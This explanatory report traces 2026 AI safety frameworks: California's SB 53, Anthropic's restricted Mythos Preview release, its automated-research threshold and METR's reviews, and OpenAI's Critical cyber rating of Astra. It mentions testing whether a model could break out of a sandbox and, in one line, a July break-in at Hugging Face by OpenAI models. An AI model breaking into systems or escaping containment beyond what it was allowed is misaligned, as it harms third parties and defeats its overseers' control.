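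A company that finds a covered model over a threshold and says nothing now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. SB 53 also protects employees who assess these risks if they report violations, which makes a finding harder to conceal. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

Violations are also hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a specific rule and a rating that seemed to trigger it.

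The law also gives companies a reason to write less specific rules. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" internal safeguards, it would have been much harder to accuse it of breaking its word. SB 53 does not set how precise a threshold must be, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but this is only a partial check and does little about a framework that was vague from the start.

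In February 2026, Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations, which reduced its own legal exposure under SB 53. A company cannot violate a recommendation, so the Attorney General has less to enforce. Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and nothing shows that SB 53 motivated it.

Companies also have a reason to avoid a High rating itself. OpenAI's cautious rating of GPT-5.3-Codex exposed it to the complaint, because the disputed clause would not have applied if the model had stayed below High. Irregular's results would have made that lower rating defensible. Because ratings depend so much on judgement, another company could honestly choose a lower one, and the good-faith exemption would probably protect it.

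OpenAI did not take that course in February, even though the law was already in force. But under its own reading of the framework, the High rating required only safeguards it had already built. The incentive to avoid a rating is much stronger when the company lacks the required safeguards, especially at Critical, where OpenAI would have to halt development.

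## Claude Mythos Preview: a warning that came with restricted release, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not offer to the public. It said that models like this one could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks when it made this decision. Two months earlier, OpenAI, which did have one, had released GPT-5.3-Codex despite rating it High in cybersecurity.

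Anthropic gave access to selected defenders instead. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

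### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's hacking ability as its main reason for restricting the release. In a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so strictly speaking it did not declare that the model had crossed one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), then in force, set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. Anthropic remained free to withhold a model for other reasons, as the company had made explicit in an update that took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement.

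Anthropic's previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), gave cyberattacks a lower status than weapons. It listed "Cyber Operations" under "ongoing assessment" because Anthropic did not yet know where to set the threshold or what safeguards to require. The company promised to test models for cyber abilities and to consider tiered access or phased deployment for those that had them. Project Glasswing closely resembles that plan, but Anthropic had removed the passage from its policy six weeks earlier.

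Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026, the day the company gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. There is no evidence that the two events were connected. GovAI noted that Anthropic did not explain the removal. It suggested that the company may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's definitions support that explanation. In its safety policy, "catastrophic risk" means something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, does cover cyberattacks. Under both the framework and SB 53, financial damage alone can make a single incident count as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could do that much damage without destabilising global systems. But the system card's footnote mentions only the safety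 policy, and Anthropic did not present the restriction as a requirement of the compliance framework.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy, May 2025 | Thresholds with required safeguards | Ongoing assessment, no threshold |
| Safety policy, April 2026 | Two thresholds, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Not listed |
| Compliance framework | Covered | Covered |
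| Finding on Mythos Preview | Hard to be confident about known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones | Large advance, with no threshold to compare it with |
| Response | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges | Access for vetted partners only; classifiers that monitor but do not block |

Anthropic therefore applied its strictest restriction in the area where its policy required none. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

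Other developers have also found cyber thresholds hard to set. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of this industry body names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in a published framework, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them is challenging. Still, Anthropic has had several chances to add a cyber threshold since April. In his review of the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its core dangers. He accepted that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice.

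Without a cyber threshold, Anthropic did not have to say in advance which test results would lead it to restrict a model or lift the restriction. It also had less reason to withhold a warning. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy was that burdensome obligations gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A cyber warning carried no such obligations, so Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily.

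Critics accused Anthropic of breaking one procedural rule. Its policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic included this discussion in the system card on 7 April, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that it missed the deadline. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If partner access counted as public deployment in April, it is hard to see why the earlier access did not, although "public" does not describe either well.

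### What the tests showed

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in real software that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

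Outsiders could check only a small part of this at the time. Anthropic described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. These would let Anthropic prove later that it had written the details by April, but they did not show that the flaws were real or serious. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details, since publishing unfixed flaws would have helped attackers.

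The CyberGym benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a general description of each. With one attempt at each, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, reproduced 67%, a difference of about 240 vulnerabilities. On an older set of 35 hacking challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at every challenge, so that set could no longer measure its ability.

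The gap was larger when the models had to turn flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts with a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. In a formal version of the test with 250 trials, Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. However, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes depended on the same two flaws, and the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other layers of defence. The test therefore shows a large improvement over Opus 4.6, but not that Mythos Preview could break into an up-to-date browser.

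In external tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The testers concluded that it could on its own attack at least small company networks with weak security. They treated the results as a lower bound because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

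This evidence strongly supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance. It is less direct evidence for the claim that the model surpassed nearly all human experts, because the published tests mostly compare Mythos Preview with other models.

### The first reactions

Software companies responded mainly by joining the programme. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access through Amazon's cloud service the same day. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, also joined and offered the model through their clouds. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

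Independent commentators were broadly supportive. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a consequential breakthrough and a departure from how companies had previously released such models. Both wrote within a day of the announcement, so they were judging Anthropic's account rather than the programme's results.

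Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos Preview because the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but some people still gained access without permission. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's own disclosures, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms gained unauthorised access to several models in April. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic noticed. The company then cut them off within 90 minutes, and they did not get the model's weights.

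### Fable 5 and the return to general release

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has the same weights as a new restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, but more classifiers to block dangerous use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would route certain requests, including some on cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

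This fits what Anthropic said in April, when it made wider access conditional on better safeguards. The company alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported no clear timeline for a broader program for vetted users. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement that gave unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

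On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline. It disagreed with the government's handling, as Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

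In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access. Those who qualify can use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks. The Glasswing partners moved into one of these levels. By then, Anthropic was offering everyone a version with the hacking help blocked and letting vetted users apply for more access, rather than choosing between releasing a model and withholding it.

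### The argument that danger warnings are marketing

Critics often object that a company that calls its product dangerous is mainly advertising it. Much about the Mythos Preview announcement supports this objection. Alongside its warning, Anthropic claimed the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests. A warning may impress customers more than high scores because it looks like an admission. Restricted access makes the product seem exclusive and prevents most outsiders from testing the claims. Critics can also point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 and that turned out to be harmless.

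The restriction also favoured large customers. The launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, which could start fixing their systems before smaller firms had seen the model. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they also gained a lead over competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could sell access to the model through their clouds. Once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 later cost $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic valued the credits at $100 million using its own prices, so they probably cost the company less.

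Finally, a warning can encourage rules that hurt rivals more than the company giving it. Anthropic offered to help governments assess the risks, suggested that an independent body might take over large security projects, and invited other developers to help it set industry standards. If governments then required developers to vet users and monitor their requests, Anthropic would already have the systems to do so. A small developer would have to build them, and one that publishes its weights could not comply, because it cannot control who runs a downloaded model. Anthropic also had no cyber threshold, so it could issue the warning and end the restriction when it suited the company, and nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

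### How well the argument holds up

The claim that the warning was advertising is weakest where it implies that the danger was invented. Maintainers fixed real flaws that the model had found, and external testers saw it complete an attack that no earlier model had completed. Google and Microsoft had little reason to help a competitor exaggerate, though free credits and cloud sales gave them some reason to join. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, also rejected the comparison with GPT-2. He argued that OpenAI had acted on a general worry about a model whose effects it did not understand, while Anthropic was specifically worried that anyone with a credit card could get a supply of new attacks on most important software.

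Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping its best model from nearly all its customers for nine weeks, although they could have used it for ordinary programming and research. This makes the warning more credible, because a company interested only in publicity could have issued it and released the model with weaker safeguards. Nobody outside the company can say by how much, since Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the lost revenue. It kept selling its other models, and some of the lost sales may only have been delayed, since customers who could not buy Mythos Preview in April could buy Fable 5 in June.

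Starting with large companies made sense for security, because a fix in Linux or a major browser protects everyone who uses it. That reason justifies most of the list better than it justifies the head start for security vendors, and the approach does little for a small firm whose own software nobody on the list maintains. Maintainers of open-source software could also apply for access. The $4 million for open-source groups was small next to the $100 million in credits, even though volunteers maintain some of the most widely used code.

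The charge about regulation is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. In June, government action took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. That counts against the idea that the company could steer regulation to its advantage, but it does not show what Anthropic wanted in April. A company can also sincerely support rules that benefit it.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was probably both accurate and good for its business. The evidence that the model was dangerous does not depend on Anthropic's motives. But the company's decisions about who should get access first, and for how long, depended much more on its own judgement, and the commercial benefits are a good reason to want an outside check on those decisions.

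## Anthropic and the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, 2026

Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it restricted Mythos Preview, but it did have one for AI research. In November 2026, it declared that this threshold had been met. At the start of the year, a model reached the threshold, called AI R&D-4 (for research and development), if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. Anthropic called this a very high threshold. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not reach it, because the job also requires reliable work on long projects.

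The danger from faster AI research is indirect. A model that does research can help build a more capable successor, which can then help build the next one sooner. Developers would reach other thresholds, including those for weapons, with less time to test each model and prepare safeguards. Google's safety buffer, for example, might no longer give enough warning. Outsiders would have even less time, because a developer can use a new model internally before the public knows it exists. Anthropic also treats models' ability to do AI research as an early sign of whether they could automate other kinds of research, some of which could be dangerous in themselves.

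### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it could no longer base this conclusion on automated tests. Anthropic had set a limit in advance, below which a model's scores would easily rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored roughly at that limit. The tests were short tasks, so the high scores did not show that the model could do a researcher's whole job.

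Anthropic relied instead on impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

Five of them had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

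The company admitted that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, partly because nobody had a good way to measure some of what the threshold described. It had prepared for this when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one. Each report would meet the standard that the policy set for models over the threshold. The company published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February.

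Anthropic had taken a similar precaution when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, but in that case it said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. For Opus 4.6, it prepared the report that crossing the AI research threshold would have required, but said the model was below that threshold.

### METR's review of the survey

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined this argument after Anthropic repeated it in its February risk report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

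The main problem was that the lowest probability employees could choose for a replacement within three months was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Sixteen identical answers could therefore come from a group that, on average, thought the model nearly as likely as not to reach the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

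Anthropic also worded the survey in ways that might have encouraged low answers. It told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But even a gentle follow-up can skew the result if nobody checks whether some of the other 11 also misunderstood the question.

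One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote that it would be accurate to say that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, but METR (2026) recommends the original, which covers the report as first written. The missing answer matters because Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on this survey and the unanimity it reported was partly its own interpretation, though the wide range covered by the lowest option matters more.

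METR also thought that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out fully automated research. Progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people decided only what to study.

METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of other evidence, including its own tests. By the time of the review, people had also used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic could not have had this evidence from months of use when it decided to release the model.

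### How Anthropic rewrote the threshold

Anthropic replaced its safety policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6. By July, the policy defined the threshold by the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research explains the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

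This definition has a good case behind it because it measures the acceleration that makes automated research dangerous, and it covers METR's example of models that do everything except choose the direction. A company can also estimate its pace of progress from data, whereas it is hard to say when a model could do someone's whole job. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic can declare a crossing before the doubling has happened, which gives everyone else more warning. However, an expectation is a judgement that outsiders cannot check by testing a released model.

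The case against the change is that Anthropic revised the threshold as its models approached it. In his review of the August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz wrote that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the developer to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He accepted that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a crossing is pending. He thought the new wording on AI research was harder to parse but fine. He also expected developers to act on an obvious danger even if their rules did not cover it.

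The timing supports the charge, since Anthropic rewrote the policy just after its tests had stopped giving clear results under the old definition. But the new threshold was still reachable, since Anthropic declared it met less than nine months later. The consequences of crossing the threshold changed more than the threshold itself. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to carry out the plans it has set for the threshold, and in February it wrote that it would make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not fully automate research. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, calls for a halt in development when a model reaches Critical in self-improvement. Anthropic made declaring a crossing less burdensome, which is consistent with its argument that heavy obligations had discouraged declarations.

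### The August risk report and its private version

By the summer, outside testers had also run out of hard enough tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task.

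Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered its models up to 15 July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though the blogger's review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that it did so with less conviction. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

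Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. The size of its lead depended on the measure. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's overall capabilities index, a lead that Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspected that the index understated Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and might not have given it many general skills.

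Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain about the speed of its research in a private version of the report, which METR read, than in the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

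In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was not false, since it matched the company's best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it had crossed the policy's threshold of exactly two. With that doubt included, the August report would have been a declaration much like the one on Claude Opus 4. The public learned how close the estimate was to the threshold nearly three months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR the private version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight body, could have requested an external review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz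 wrote.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. It did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

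Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025. The figures below come from Brinsa and from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
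| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up, October | About 12 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in each model's score, not for METR's choice of models or assumptions. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may be weak evidence of whether models are improving as fast at open-ended work.

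The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders who tracked only released models would therefore have had reason to doubt an acceleration that Anthropic's own data supported.

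METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. By METR's estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That fits a policy that requires only a plausible link to automation, but it would not meet a stricter rule requiring AI to account for the whole doubling.

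Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published numbers make this plausible but don't settle it. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that this period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. The ratio might be below two if measured against a faster earlier period. But expected progress also counts, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

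### Why staff might feel 12 times faster

The staff estimate comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their work. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra explains how the estimate is compatible with models improving only twice as fast.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and on how efficient the training methods are. Faster researchers improve only the methods. If better methods normally supply half of the growth in capabilities, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

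Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the two matter about equally. With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises this range to about ten times the labour, because the easiest discoveries come first and each new one takes more work.

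This is close to the employees' own figure, but the match is weak evidence for either number, because Cotra considers her estimate very uncertain and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. The calculation is more useful for showing that a developer could truthfully say AI had made its researchers several times faster and still be below Anthropic's threshold.

### What readers could not check

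Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, its reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. METR could state its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

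Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that the details were commercially sensitive. This reason is hard to dismiss, because if the danger is that AI research goes too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions served which purpose.

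METR had more independence in November than in the spring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the spring review, although it did not block or redact any of it. For the November assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could show lawmakers the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

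### A declaration to investors

Anthropic used filings for its planned stock market listing to declare that it had met the threshold. On 2 November, it filed a revised prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two documents three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment, in which it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

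One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model, while the filing is based on Anthropic's expectations of future progress. But someone who read only the system card, where developers usually publish such findings, would have thought that the threshold had not been met.

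Under the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages can reach the full amount that investors lost, up to the offering price, whereas the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's registration statement was not yet in effect when the company filed the first amendment, so it still had time to correct the statement.

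This liability may help explain why Anthropic's wording became firmer within eight days. After METR publicly concluded that progress had roughly doubled, investors could have complained that "may imminently meet" understated what the company knew. Nothing published shows that lawyers prompted the change, and Anthropic may simply have finished its own assessment that week.

The threat of lawsuits also discourages exaggeration, because Anthropic now faces a legal penalty if it makes the declaration without a sound basis. This matters because an investor could take the declaration as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the company's business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The suspicion that danger warnings are marketing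 therefore applies even more directly here than it did to Mythos Preview.

Investors have less legal protection against a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The special protection that US law gives to companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, but the Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it proves mistaken. Such an opinion can still be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic based its determination on expectations, so an investor would have to show that the company did not really hold them or had hidden how weak the grounds were.

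Securities law is also concerned with the value of the shares, so it requires Anthropic to disclose a public danger only if it matters to investors. The declaration did not commit the company to slowing down. Mowshowitz reports that in the original filing Anthropic was willing to host outside evaluators but considered the other proposals for pacing AI development useful only if the whole industry adopted them. If investors sued, a court could order Anthropic to hand over internal evidence about its research speed, including material it redacted from METR's assessment, but probably long after the evidence could serve as a warning.

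## Astra and OpenAI's first Critical rating, August to September 2026

Anthropic could declare its AI research threshold met without having to slow down, but OpenAI had a stricter rule for models rated Critical, the higher of its two danger levels. OpenAI first had to apply that rule in August 2026, because its unreleased model Astra had done so well in hacking tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra to the public two days later.

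### What Critical means and what it requires

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack, given only a general goal.

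OpenAI uses its High rating for models that make familiar kinds of attack easier to scale up, and reserves Critical for new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent". Its Preparedness Framework warns that someone acting alone could use a Critical model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Under this rule, OpenAI can resume development before it has finished building them. A separate rule partly covers this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release, because someone could steal the model or it could attack other systems on its own.

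The framework is less clear about what OpenAI must do when it merely cannot rule out a Critical rating. It requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" that level, but does not specify whether the halt also applies to them. On 7 August, OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had to apply the safeguards but did not have to halt.

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it expected to update the document before it had a Critical model. AI Lab Watch noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model. But OpenAI rated Astra under the old version while it was still preparing the new one.

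The halt rule may also lack legal force. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said this document applies the "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework. If the halt rule is not among those parts, ignoring it might not violate California's SB 53.

### The warning, the pauses and the release

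OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of testing, and announced it the next day. "We cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", OpenAI wrote. It said it was still assessing the model. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

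OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. By 18 August, some Astra training and testing had met the controls, but a "significant number" of workloads had not, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety and alignment research.

The pause was only partial. Axios reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework calls for a halt. OpenAI may still have complied. It listed the new controls on 7 August, and by 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards and no longer had to halt. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI does not appear to have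 published a complete Critical standard.

The July break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models led to a second pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This affected some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. In its 18 August update, OpenAI gave the incident and the possible Critical rating together as reasons for slowing down, so a reader could easily overestimate how much of the slowdown the rating caused.

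| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements for training, after both events | 28 August |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | The possible Critical rating | Case by case, as each workload met the controls |

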